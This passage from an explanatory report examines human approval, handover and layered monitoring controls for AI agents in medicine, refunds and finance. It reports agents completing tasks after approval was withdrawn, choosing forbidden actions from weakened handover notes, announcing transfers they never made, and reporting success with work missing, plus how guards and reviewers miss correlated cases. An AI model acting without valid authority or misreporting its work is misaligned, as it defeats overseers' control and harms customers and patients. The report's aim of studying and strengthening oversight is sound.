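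The test used 60 scenarios with actors as patients. For comparison, 20 early-career physicians and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants conducted interviews under the same restrictions. More experienced physicians reviewed all the notes without knowing who had written them, and independent physicians rated the results. g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Reviewing its notes took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation took in an earlier study.

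The reviewing physicians' edits made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse in 13 of the 60 scenarios and improved them in only 4. For the early-career physicians' notes, edits improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios. About 18% of g-AMIE's leading diagnoses were wrong, so the reviewers had errors to find, but they approved its message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios.

The physicians may have trusted good-looking notes too much and changed the wrong things, or the system may have been better at these cases than they were, so that most changes were bound to hurt. The study can't show which explanation is right because nobody planted errors in the notes to see whether reviewers would catch them. The scenarios were also artificial and the clinicians weren't used to text consultations, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

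A physician's signature makes the physician accountable to the patient for the decision, but it may not make the diagnosis more accurate. A clinic that expects the signature to improve accuracy should test that separately, for instance by having a second physician judge some cases before seeing the system's proposal.

The ban on individual medical advice was partly a soft control. A second model checked each of g-AMIE's replies and could rewrite it up to three times, but raters still found such advice in 10% of the consultations. The rule that no diagnosis goes out without approval is only as reliable as that check, because g-AMIE can reveal a diagnosis during the conversation.

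### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing a gradual withdrawal of human approval with real patients. In January 2026, the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its own requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene.

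The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either the office or the company can end it at any time. The system may renew a listed drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

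A renewal goes through these steps:

1. An outside service verifies the patient's identity.
2. The patient photographs the label or bottle, and the system matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a prescription network, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.
4. It asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
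5. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and so can the pharmacist who receives the prescription.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. A later review can reveal a mistake and help future patients, but the patient who was prescribed the drug may already have taken it.

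If the physicians find no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that 250 cases in a row would contain none. A rate of 1.2% would mean about 12 serious errors among the next 1,000 patients. This calculation assumes that physicians notice every serious error.

The monthly reports must include how often physicians agreed with the AI. This figure can be misleading, because a physician who approves everything without reading will agree 100% of the time. The reports would be more informative if some physicians made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

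About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorising every request. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the system and the clinicians disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk from none to "minor-to-moderate". An outside team had found weaknesses under deliberate attack, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

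The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. Access affects the physician's review as well as the AI's decision, because without the record even a careful physician may not see an abnormal kidney test that the patient forgot to mention.

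By July the board wanted the pilot halted (Constantin, 2026, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*). Utah instead expanded its programme. By October it also included the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The absence of reported serious incidents in the first three months is reassuring about the system with a clinician's approval, but it is much weaker evidence about the system without that approval.

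### Fewer stops or approval of everything

An agent must stop for human review where the law reserves a decision for a person, as with denials of care in California, so a company can't reduce the number of these reviews to save reviewers' attention. It has more choice about when to require review for refunds.

Suppose the shop receives 20,000 refund requests a month, 100 of which it should not pay. It could send every request to a supervisor, or have code select 500 for a closer look. Assume the 500 include 80 of the 100 bad requests and that supervisors perform like Hossain and colleagues' volunteers.

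| Arrangement | Reviewer hours | Bad refunds paid | Good refunds refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything, with a short description | 91 | 55 | 1,660 |
| Everything, with the ledger screen | 184 | 24 | 2,820 |
| 500 selected requests, with the ledger screen | 4.6 | 39 | 60 |

Reviewing only selected requests does better on all three measures than reviewing every request with a short description. It would still let fewer bad refunds through if the selection included only 60 of the 100 bad requests, which is roughly the break-even point. Reviewing every request with the better screen would stop the most bad refunds, but it would take more than one full-time employee and refuse thousands of honest customers. That estimate also assumes that reviewers are as careful with the 20,000th request as with the first.

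The refusal figures are probably too high. The volunteers knew nothing about the customers and saw a violation in half of their cases, which would make anyone suspicious. Supervisors who rarely see a bad refund would probably refuse fewer good refunds and approve more bad ones.

How well human approval works depends most on how well code selects the cases for review. A $500 threshold catches expensive refunds, which are not always the doubtful ones. The shop could add other triggers, such as a missing record, a third claim in a month or a photograph that a model flags as suspicious. It should also send a small random sample of the remaining refunds to a supervisor, because otherwise nobody will learn what the triggers miss.

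## Pausing a case, handing it over and resuming it

When code holds the $620 refund for a supervisor, the case stops in the middle of the agent's loop. The supervisor may take ten minutes or several days to answer. In that time, the shop may restart its server or install a new version of the agent, the customer may write again, and another employee may take over. If the case exists only in one running program's memory, any of these events can erase it or cause the agent to start again and repeat something it has already done. The software therefore has to save the case at every pause, in a form that any copy of the program can resume from.

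### What to save

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design for company agents. When a tool call needs approval, the software saves the tool's name, its inputs, the records those inputs refer to and a risk assessment. After approval, the software continues from the saved call, so the amount of a refund, for example, can't change while the case waits. The agent can do other work in the meantime, such as telling the customer that the refund is under review. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reason and can pass it on.

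Those four items are enough to carry out the call, but they don't prove what the supervisor agreed to. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes an approval record that also includes the evidence the reviewer saw, the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version and the times. A separate program holds the only key to the outside system and compares the pending action with this record before acting. The paper tests the design by rebuilding such records from 271,035 public traces of code review, translation and writing assistance. The test suggests that the design is feasible, but it isn't evidence that a company using it would make fewer mistakes.

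A resumed agent also needs a record of how far the work has got. *StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate desktop software. The system saves the current requirements, useful values such as file names, and the evidence for what is already done. It marks each requirement as pending, verified or invalidated, and changes that status only after a separate check, even if the agent reports success. The agent can then resume without rereading the whole history.

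For the espresso machine, the shop could combine these designs:

| What to save | Example | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The pending action | Refund $620 on order 1058 to the original card | The model writes a new request with a different amount |
| Completed actions and their receipts | Photograph stored, no payment yet | The agent repeats a step or skips one |
| Open requirements | Supervisor's approval, then a message to the customer | The customer never hears the result |
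| Evidence, with the time of each lookup | Refund records read on Friday at 10 a.m. | The agent pays on the basis of old facts |
| The approval | Who approved what, on which evidence, under which policy version | The shop can't justify the payment to an auditor |
| Promises to the customer | "You will hear from us by Tuesday" | The next employee contradicts the agent |
| A one-time key for the payment | One key, saved with the approval | A retry pays twice |
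| An owner and a deadline | Refund desk, Tuesday noon | The case waits forever |

### What "resume" means in five frameworks

Few companies write their own code for pausing and resuming an agent. Most use a framework, a software library that saves an agent's run and continues it later. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) sets out six properties that a framework should have and tests the July 2026 releases of five frameworks. Most of the tests used ordinary code in place of a language model, so their results did not depend on a model's random output.

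| Property | In plain words | For the refund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last saved state | The photograph is still on file after a restart |
| Effect exactly-once | A completed action doesn't happen again | The customer gets one confirmation email |
| Fork determinism | If somebody deliberately reopens a decision and answers differently, the new answer counts | A supervisor who changes "approve" to "refuse" gets a refusal |
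| Checkpoint validity | The software rejects invalid data instead of saving it | A case without an amount produces an error at once |
| Consume-once | One approval works once | One click leads to one payment |
| Recovery determinism | Two restarts from the same saved record redo the same steps | Either of the shop's servers can take over with the same result |

No two frameworks behaved alike:

| Framework | Result |
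| --- | --- |
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Continued correctly after an ordinary pause, but repeated completed work after a crash, ignored a changed answer and saved invalid data without warning |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Passed the tests with one way of pausing; with another, repeated the code before the pause, as its documentation warns |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Repeated completed work, although the documentation for one of its two mechanisms promises that it won't |
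| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | Repeated nothing, but could not resume after a crash in the middle of a step |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Passed the few tests that applied to it, and rejected tampered data with an error |

A company that moves its agent from one framework to another may therefore start paying twice without having changed its own rules.

The CrewAI result also shows why a company can't rely on the framework's records to find duplicates. After the restart, the saved total was 11, which was correct even though the first step had run twice, because the framework had rebuilt the total from its starting value. If that step had charged a card, only the card company's records would have shown the second charge.

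Khan killed the program while a case was waiting for a person, and this caused no problems in any of the three frameworks where the test was possible. The failures occurred when a program crashed during a step or when several programs resumed the same case. The tests show that these failures happen, but not how often they affect customers, and later releases may behave differently. Khan also publishes a package that fixes some of these failures.

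### One approval, two payments

The most worrying result for refunds is that when several LangGraph processes (running copies of the program) resume the same paused step at about the same time, each can carry out the approved action. With 16 processes starting together, one approval produced 16 actions in all ten repetitions, on both databases tested. Across 400 runs with between 2 and 16 processes, Khan counted 2,628 actions where there should have been 400. A second "approve" message that arrived after the first had finished did nothing, as it should.

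This can happen in a shop without any attacker:

1. The supervisor approves the $620 refund. The approval system sends a message, and worker A, one of several copies of the shop's software, opens the case and finds it waiting for approval.
2. Worker A starts the payment, which takes two seconds. The approval system has received no acknowledgement, so it sends the message again.
3. Worker B receives the second message. The saved case doesn't yet show that the approval has been used, so B also finds it waiting.
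4. Both workers pay. The saved case shows one refund, and the customer has $1,240.

The risk of a duplicate lasts about as long as the approved step takes to run. When Khan made the step last two seconds, four processes that started up to one second apart all ran it. When the starts were spread over three seconds, about 90% did. A step that waits for a slow bank or a model's answer leaves more time for a duplicate.

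A card company might reject the second $620 refund because it exceeds the original purchase, but it wouldn't have that reason to reject two refunds of $200. The shop's own limit on total refunds may not help either, since both workers can read the total before either payment appears in it.

In the first part of the repair, a worker must claim the approval before starting the approved step, by writing a row in a shared database that accepts only one row per approval. Worker A succeeds, and worker B gets an error and stops. Khan first put this check where LangGraph saves the approval, but the duplicates continued because the software refused worker B only after B had paid. When the check was moved to where the software loads the paused case, the action happened once in each of the ten repetitions on each database. Khan's package leaves the check off by default, because an employee who opens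 a paused case just to look at it would also use up the claim unless the software marks the request as an inspection.

A claim doesn't solve the problem of a lost reply. Suppose worker A sends the payment, the bank pays, and A's server fails before the reply arrives. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats an approval as used from just before the payment goes out, and it stays used after a crash, so a restarted program has no authority to pay again. This prevents a double payment but leaves the shop unsure whether it has paid once or not at all.

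A one-time key, or idempotency key, settles that question. It is an identifier sent with the payment request. A payment provider that supports such keys carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result, so the shop can safely send the request again. The key must stay the same on every attempt, so Bindschaedler and colleagues derive it from the approval record instead of generating a new one each time. They also note that the guarantee depends on how well the outside system handles the key.

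With these repairs, the refund runs as follows:

1. The supervisor approves $620 on order 1058, and software saves the approval with its key.
2. Worker A claims the approval. Worker B's claim fails, and B stops.
3. Worker A reads the order, the earlier refunds and any fraud warning again, and checks that the approval still stands. If a relevant fact has changed, the case goes back to the supervisor.
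4. Worker A sends the payment with the key.
5. If no reply arrives, the software repeats the same request with the same key. It never creates a new key for an old approval.
6. The software saves the provider's receipt and marks the case as paid. Only then does the agent tell the customer.

Existing software can also provide much of this. Khan ran the same kind of workload on DBOS, a "durable execution" engine built to survive crashes, and DBOS passed every test. It took 2.9 to 5 times as long as LangGraph to respond to an approval, but that hardly matters when a refund has already waited days for one. The shop still needs to supply its own key for payments to an outside provider.

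### Approvals that go out of date

Step 3 includes a fresh check because a genuine, unused approval may no longer be right. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a company approves payment of invoice 4711 and then blocks the vendor. The invoice and the payment request haven't changed, so a check of the request alone would let the payment through. Their system ties each approval to the state of the records when it was given, to one version of the plan and to one execution. A change in any of these invalidates the approval.

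Agents can't be trusted to notice such changes on their own. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested five models on tasks in simulated services. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent's first preparation or write, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of the conditions changed. The agent received a notice in some runs, a tool for checking the status in others, and neither in the rest. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task without valid authority.

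| Model | No notice | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's safety filter refused the other runs.

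The first column is partly unfair to the models, since in 22 of the 36 cases nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. In the other 14, its ordinary tools would have shown it, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of them and Sonnet 5.5 in 9. The strongest models nearly always stopped when somebody told them about the change. But only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly used the status tool, so giving an agent a tool for checking is a poor substitute for running the check in code.

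When the service rechecked the approval as part of making the change, no unauthorised change went through. This follows from the design, because the service and the scoring used the same rule. The recheck took less than a millisecond on average. An ordinary test would not have revealed the need for the recheck. On three tasks from τ-bench, the earliest of Sierra's customer-service tests, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval just before the agent made its change. Four of the five models made the change every time, and the official scorer gave them full marks because it checks only the final database.

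A recheck must also confirm that a single approval meets all the conditions, because testing each condition separately can pass a case that should fail. Suppose Ana approves the refund after seeing one photograph. The customer uploads a second, and Ben approves after seeing both but then withdraws his approval. A test for an active approval passes because Ana's is still active, and a test for whether an approver has seen the latest file passes because Ben has. But the only active approval is Ana's, which she gave before the second photograph was uploaded.

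Reusing an old approval for a similar new case can save reviewers' time. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the policy version is the same, the relevant facts match exactly after minor formatting differences are removed, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. The software then writes a new record for the new case, with a link to the old decision. Few refunds would qualify, because the customer, order and photograph differ each time. Reuse suits repetitive work better, such as approving the same translated sentence in two documents.

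### How a blocker becomes a remark

Agents often hand cases to each other in written notes, and a missing approval can appear in a note without being marked as a reason to stop. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a vendor summary that may not leave the company until the security team approves it. The first agent identifies the problem correctly, but the approval is described in the handover note as a formality to complete later, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

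Their main experiment had 1,296 runs. In each, a reviewing model had correctly identified the blocker, meaning an unmet condition that forbids an action. A model then wrote a handover note, and another model chose an action from the note without access to the full policy. Four of the conditions show the range of results:

| How the note came about | Blocker lost its force | Forbidden action chosen |
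| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocker copied unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summary in a format designed to keep the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |

A blocker counted as disabled if the note made it sound optional, postponed it or left out details needed to act on it. Repeated summarising disabled nearly all the blockers, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to almost twice as many forbidden actions. An incomplete note can still make an agent hesitate, whereas wording such as "check if you have concerns" implies that it can continue.

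In a separate test, Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, most of them damaged, and ran each through two set-ups, for 128 runs per condition. With the notes as they were, the next agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers put back four fields. For the shop's refund these would be:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Stop status | Do not pay |
| Prerequisite | A supervisor must approve $620 on order 1058 |
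| Who may resolve it | The refund supervisor on duty |
| Fallback | Tell the customer that the refund is under review |

The stop status had the largest effect. The rate was 7% when the researchers restored every field except the stop status, and it stayed at 0% when they left out any one of the other three.

An instruction to check authorisation before acting worked almost as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of runs. But 95.3% of the notes were still damaged, and a company that checks only the final action would not notice. If such a note later reaches an agent without that instruction, or an employee who assumes that somebody has dealt with the approval, the risk of a forbidden action returns.

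The tasks were synthetic, with fixed permissions and a short list of possible actions. The agents that received the notes were told to treat them as authoritative and not to stop for caveats alone, which probably raised the number of forbidden actions. The chain of summaries was simulated within a single model response. Results also varied widely between models. GPT-5.4-mini chose no forbidden action in the main experiment, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro with reasoning chose one in 58.3% of runs. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to what would happen in a particular company, though the way the notes failed is plausible.

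The shop can avoid most of the risk by keeping blockers out of free text. Software can store the four fields and copy them unchanged into every note, much as Chen's method adds standing rules back after each summary. The payment tool should check for the approval regardless of what the note contains.

### Finishing only what remains

Besides knowing the blockers, which set out what it must not do yet, the next agent has to know which work is finished and which is still owed. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Restart*, study this problem when a cheap model starts a task and a stronger one takes over. In their example, a user wants to pay one outstanding invoice and have the receipt sent on. The first model has selected invoice INV-42, the user has confirmed it, and the payment has gone through. The second model must not pay again or switch to another invoice, and it can't report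 success before the receipt has arrived.

Their method, called residual completion, works in five steps:

1. Software records the confirmed choices and the completed actions, using receipts from the tools. INV-42 is chosen and paid.
2. It lists what is still owed, here the delivery of the receipt. The second model can't change this list.
3. The second model drafts the whole remaining plan, on a copy of the system where one is available.
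4. Code compares the plan with the list. It rejects a plan that pays again or leaves out the receipt, before the second model has changed anything.
5. The plan runs, and each duty counts as done only when the live system returns a matching receipt.

The separate list is what protects against omissions, which a guard on single calls can't detect.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on five sets of tool-using tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini started and GPT-5.5 finished, the average success rate was 70.8%, compared with 69.6% when GPT-5.5 did everything, and the average cost was 34.6% of GPT-5.5's. The difference in success is too small to matter much, so the benefit is the lower cost. Weaker early work can reduce the success rate, however. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started and GPT-5.6 Sol finished, success was 5 points lower than with Sol alone, and the cost was 57.4% of Sol's.

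A second comparison started all versions from the same handover points:

| What the stronger model works with | Average success | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It simply takes over | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| It also gets the list of what is done and owed | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| It also drafts the whole remaining plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Code also checks the plan and the live receipts | 70.8% | $38.80 |

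Most of the saving came from the list, while the largest gain in success came from the checks in the last row.

The method depends on a complete list of the required changes. In an audit, the software had found 62 of 68. Later checks stopped four of the six cases with omissions, but in the other two the system reported success although work was missing. The method also doesn't undo anything. If a step fails halfway through, the attempt ends, and the next one has to start with a new list based on what has happened so far.

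Deng and colleagues, working with conversations, had a model extract the list from the user's request. The shop can write its list with code instead, because every approved refund leaves the same duties: pay the money, save the receipt and tell the customer. Somebody still has to enter unusual promises, such as "we will also collect the broken machine".

### Handing the case to a person

An employee who takes over needs the same information in a form that takes a minute to read. Hospitals have worked on this problem for years, because a patient's care passes to another doctor at every change of shift. I-PASS, a widely used method, structures the conversation under five headings, which carry over fairly well to customer support:

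| I-PASS heading | In a hospital | In the refund case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable or needs watching | Urgent: the customer was promised an answer by noon |
| Patient summary | Reason for admission, events so far, current plan | Cracked espresso machine, order 1058, $620, photograph on file |
| Action list | Tasks for this shift, with times | Approve or refuse the refund; no money has gone out |
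| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What may go wrong and what to do then | Do not pay without approval; if the supervisor refuses, offer a repair |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions | The employee confirms the open decision and the blocker before accepting the case |

Starmer and colleagues tested the method in nine hospitals that train paediatricians (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, and the spoken handovers took no longer than before. The researchers compared each hospital before and after the change, without a control group, and the hospitals introduced training and supervision along with the five headings. The trial is good evidence that a structured handover programme can reduce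 errors, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from the structure alone.

This evidence also concerns handovers between doctors. An employee who receives a case from an agent can't rely on shared training or on a tone of voice that signals doubt. Sun et al. and Deng et al. tested handovers between models, so their results also don't show how often an employee would miss a blocker in an agent's note.

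The shop can at least have software, rather than the model, fill in the parts of the handover where an error would be serious. The software can copy the amount, receipts, blocker, deadline and promises from the saved case. The model can draft the short summary, with a link to the full conversation so an employee can check it. In a clinic, software should likewise copy the medicines, allergies and pending test results from the patient's record.

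Responsibility has to pass to the employee at a definite moment, when they accept the case. Software should then remove the agent's access to the payment tool for that order, because otherwise both might act. Until then, the case belongs to a named queue with a deadline, and a supervisor gets an alert if the deadline passes. The agent should tell the customer about the transfer only after the software has made it. This would prevent what happened in PolicyGuide's telecom tests, where the agent announced transfers without making them.

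The employee may later return the case to the agent, for example to have it arrange the repair. The saved case then records the employee's decision as a completed action, with a name and a time, and the agent starts from the updated list of open duties. The earlier approval for $620 no longer applies, because the shop has chosen a repair instead of a refund.

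## Testing the combined controls and estimating what still gets through

A company with several controls around its agent still needs to know how many forbidden actions will get past all of them and how many legitimate ones they will block. It can make a rough first estimate from published error rates, but it then has to replace that estimate with results from its own tests, because the published rates come from other people's policies, requests and reviewers.

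### One month at the shop

Suppose the shop receives 10,000 requests in a month, 200 of which its policy forbids. Applying the *AgentPolicyForge* rates for a prompt and for a trained guard, and letting reviewers approve 24% to 55% of unsafe requests, as in the study by Hossain and colleagues, gives:

| Arrangement | Forbidden requests carried out | Legitimate requests refused | Requests a person reads |
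| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy in the prompt | 30 | 860 | 0 |
| Trained guard | 16 | 730 | 0 |
| Guard, then a person reads everything it lets through | 4 to 9 | 1,490 to 2,020 | 9,080 |
| Guard, then a person reads only what it flags as doubtful | 9 to 12 | 770 to 800 | 500 |

Of the last two rows, the one with fewer forbidden requests has more refusals, because the screen that helped volunteers catch unsafe requests also made them refuse more legitimate ones.

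In the last row, the guard asks for verification instead of blocking. It would flag about 10 forbidden requests and 490 legitimate ones. It would miss another 6 forbidden requests, which no reviewer would see. Compared with a full review, this lets through a few more forbidden requests, but it takes about a twentieth of the reading and turns away far fewer honest customers.

None of these rates was measured in a shop. The policies in *AgentPolicyForge* are synthetic, each violation is visible in a single tool call, and the attacks were fixed in advance. The reviewers were volunteers who saw far more unsafe requests than a supervisor would, and their 55% isn't an upper limit. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of an agent's overreaching actions. The highest rate came from people who had first written four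 permission rules. Their rules may have handled the obvious cases and left them the harder ones, though the study can't establish this.

### Why multiplying the rates is too hopeful

The third row assumes that the reviewer does as well on the guard's misses as on any other unsafe request. The correct formula for two layers is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of *those cases* that the second also misses.

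The requests that get past the guard probably look legitimate, so the reviewer may approve them too. If the reviewer approved 80% of the guard's 16 misses, about 13 would get through instead of 4. In the worst case all 16 would, so the range for the third row is 4 to 16.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this overlap on 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which a guard should block. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions. Both actually missed 5.2%, so the second judge missed about half of what the first missed.

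A layer of 174 text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own. Together with one of the judges it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(J) / ln(g),

where J is the share that all the layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3. For the rules and the judge it is about 2.1.

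Using a second judge from a different developer hardly helped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer and when they are more accurate, so a better model won't necessarily give a better second opinion. Agreement between models is also weak evidence that they are right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of three agents sorting cases, in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently, and the agents agreed with one another in 57% of the errors.

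Yang's result favours combining a model with ordinary code, but it has limits. Nobody in the test tried to write actions that would evade the rules. The rules missed 53% of a set of cloud-computing actions they weren't written for, and a layer with that miss rate adds little even if its errors are independent of the model's. On another team's test set, the overlap between the rules and the judges was about midway between none and complete. Yang therefore reports only that the main test detected no link between their errors, not that the errors are independent.

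Different kinds of layers can also fail for the same reason. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that even a small common cause can dominate the combined failure rate. Suppose the shop's code check and its supervisor each miss 1% of bad refunds for unrelated reasons. Both would then miss the same bad refund 0.01% of the time. If both also rely on a refund database that is out of date in 0.1% of cases, the combined rate is about 0.11%, eleven times as high.

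### A test procedure

The shop can measure the combined result directly by running test cases through the whole system:

1. Write the cases and decide the right outcome and required steps for each. The cases should include routine refunds, amounts just above and below each limit, missing or conflicting records, failed tools, late approvals and deliberate attempts to mislead the agent.
2. Run every case several times, since an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next trial (pass^k measures this).
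3. Report two separate scores, the share of forbidden requests carried out and the share of legitimate requests refused.
4. Rerun the cases with one control switched off at a time.
5. Check how the agent reached each correct outcome.

The second step won't correct for a poor choice of cases, and the third requires deciding in advance how to count escalations. One of Yang's judges, which often escalated cases to a person, missed 1.4% of dangerous actions if each escalation counted as a catch and 9.8% if it counted as a miss. Changing how escalations were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The shop should count an escalation as a catch only if someone will be there to deal with it.

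The removal test in step 4 shows what each part contributes. Hossain and colleagues ran this test on the program that blocked actions breaking a user's restriction. With all the program's parts in place, the agent carried out forbidden actions in 6 of 120 malicious runs. The count rose to 18 without the links showing where each file's contents came from, 27 without the comparison with the user's restriction, and 31 without the running record of earlier steps.

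Measuring a control's accuracy on its own is a poor substitute for testing the controls together. When Yang added a set of cloud rules to the rule layer, the layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Removing one control at a time can instead understate a control's value. If two controls catch the same cases, removing either one changes little, so the shop should also try removing both before it retires one.

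Another way to measure a reviewer's contribution is to switch the review on at random. In *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026), software froze each agent turn that contained tool calls, and a second model reviewed a random selection of these turns. The reviewed and unreviewed turns should otherwise be alike, so a difference in results is probably due to the review. This works well in a simulator. With real payments, the shop could randomise an extra review but not the approval its policy requires.

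Step 5 catches runs that reach the right result by luck. Wang and colleagues point out that a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. They also separate what influenced an action from what supported it, since a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. If the agent pays the right refund without checking earlier refunds, the shop should treat the run as a failure and count it separately as "right result, wrong path".

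### Failures that a good average can't offset

Averaging a test's scores can hide unapproved payments. Suppose one version of the agent resolves 97% of cases but pays without approval in 2%, while another resolves 92% and never pays without approval. A simple average could rank the first version higher.

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, rule this out for language models that advise the operators of chemical plants. Their August 2026 framework turns each piece of advice into a record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence and the agent's authority. The record then has to pass five gates:

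- The record is complete and valid.
- The evidence is valid and fits the state of the plant.
- The advice addresses the relevant hazard.
- The agent's authority and the plant's procedures permit the action.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any gate gets no overall score, because a zero would still enter an average, where good results elsewhere could offset it. Records that pass every gate receive a weighted score, in which physical consequences count for 30%. The framework also separates diagnosis from action, so a model that correctly identifies a fault but recommends a forbidden repair fails, while one that is unsure of the cause and properly escalates can pass.

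The August release of ADMITBench contains the method and two example plants, a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column, but no model results yet. It therefore doesn't show how often models fail the gates or whether choosing systems this way leads to fewer accidents. The principle rests on the argument that an unauthorised action does the same harm whatever the system's average performance.

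*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the non-profit MLCommons, applies the same idea to a whole deployed agent. Under the draft, an agent that fails a "floor" can't receive a reliability profile, however good its average performance. For an agent that sorts money-laundering alerts, the floors include never trying to file a report or contact a customer, and never inventing facts in its write-ups.

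Safety gates alone would favour an agent that refuses everything. The shop therefore also needs a limit on refused legitimate requests.

### How many clean runs are enough

Passing a gate means little unless we know how many trials were run. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives np = −ln(0.05), or about 3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

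| Independent trials without a failure | The rate is probably below |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the 3,000 trials were all forbidden requests like those the shop receives, a rate of 0.1% would mean 0.2 violations among 200 forbidden requests a month, or about one every five months. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the upper limit to about 0.16%. Every pairing of Yang's rule layer with a judge caught all 129 dangerous actions in one set, but a test that small only supports a miss rate below about 2.3%.

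The trials have to be independent. Running 100 cases 30 times each also gives 3,000 trials, but they cover only 100 situations. They can show that the agent handles those situations consistently, but the upper limit on the share of other situations in which it would fail is closer to 3%. The rule also assumes that the scoring catches every failure, and it doesn't cover attackers, who look for requests that the test left out.

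### The controls for four tasks

The six kinds of control apply to very different work, but their relative importance varies with the work. In the table below, the prescription column follows the terms of Utah's pilot, and the alert column draws on an example by Hsu and colleagues.

| Control | Refund | Court brief | Prescription renewal | Transaction alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | Refund clauses, tone, what to ask | Style, the client's position | Plain questions about side effects | How to write up an alert |
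| Evidence | Order, payment and photograph on file | Each case exists and contains the quoted words | Identity, label and current prescription match | Each statement links to a bank record |
| Limits on actions | Original card only, never above the price paid | Drafting only, no filing tool | Listed drugs only, no new drug or dose | Read-only data; no closing, filing or customer contact |
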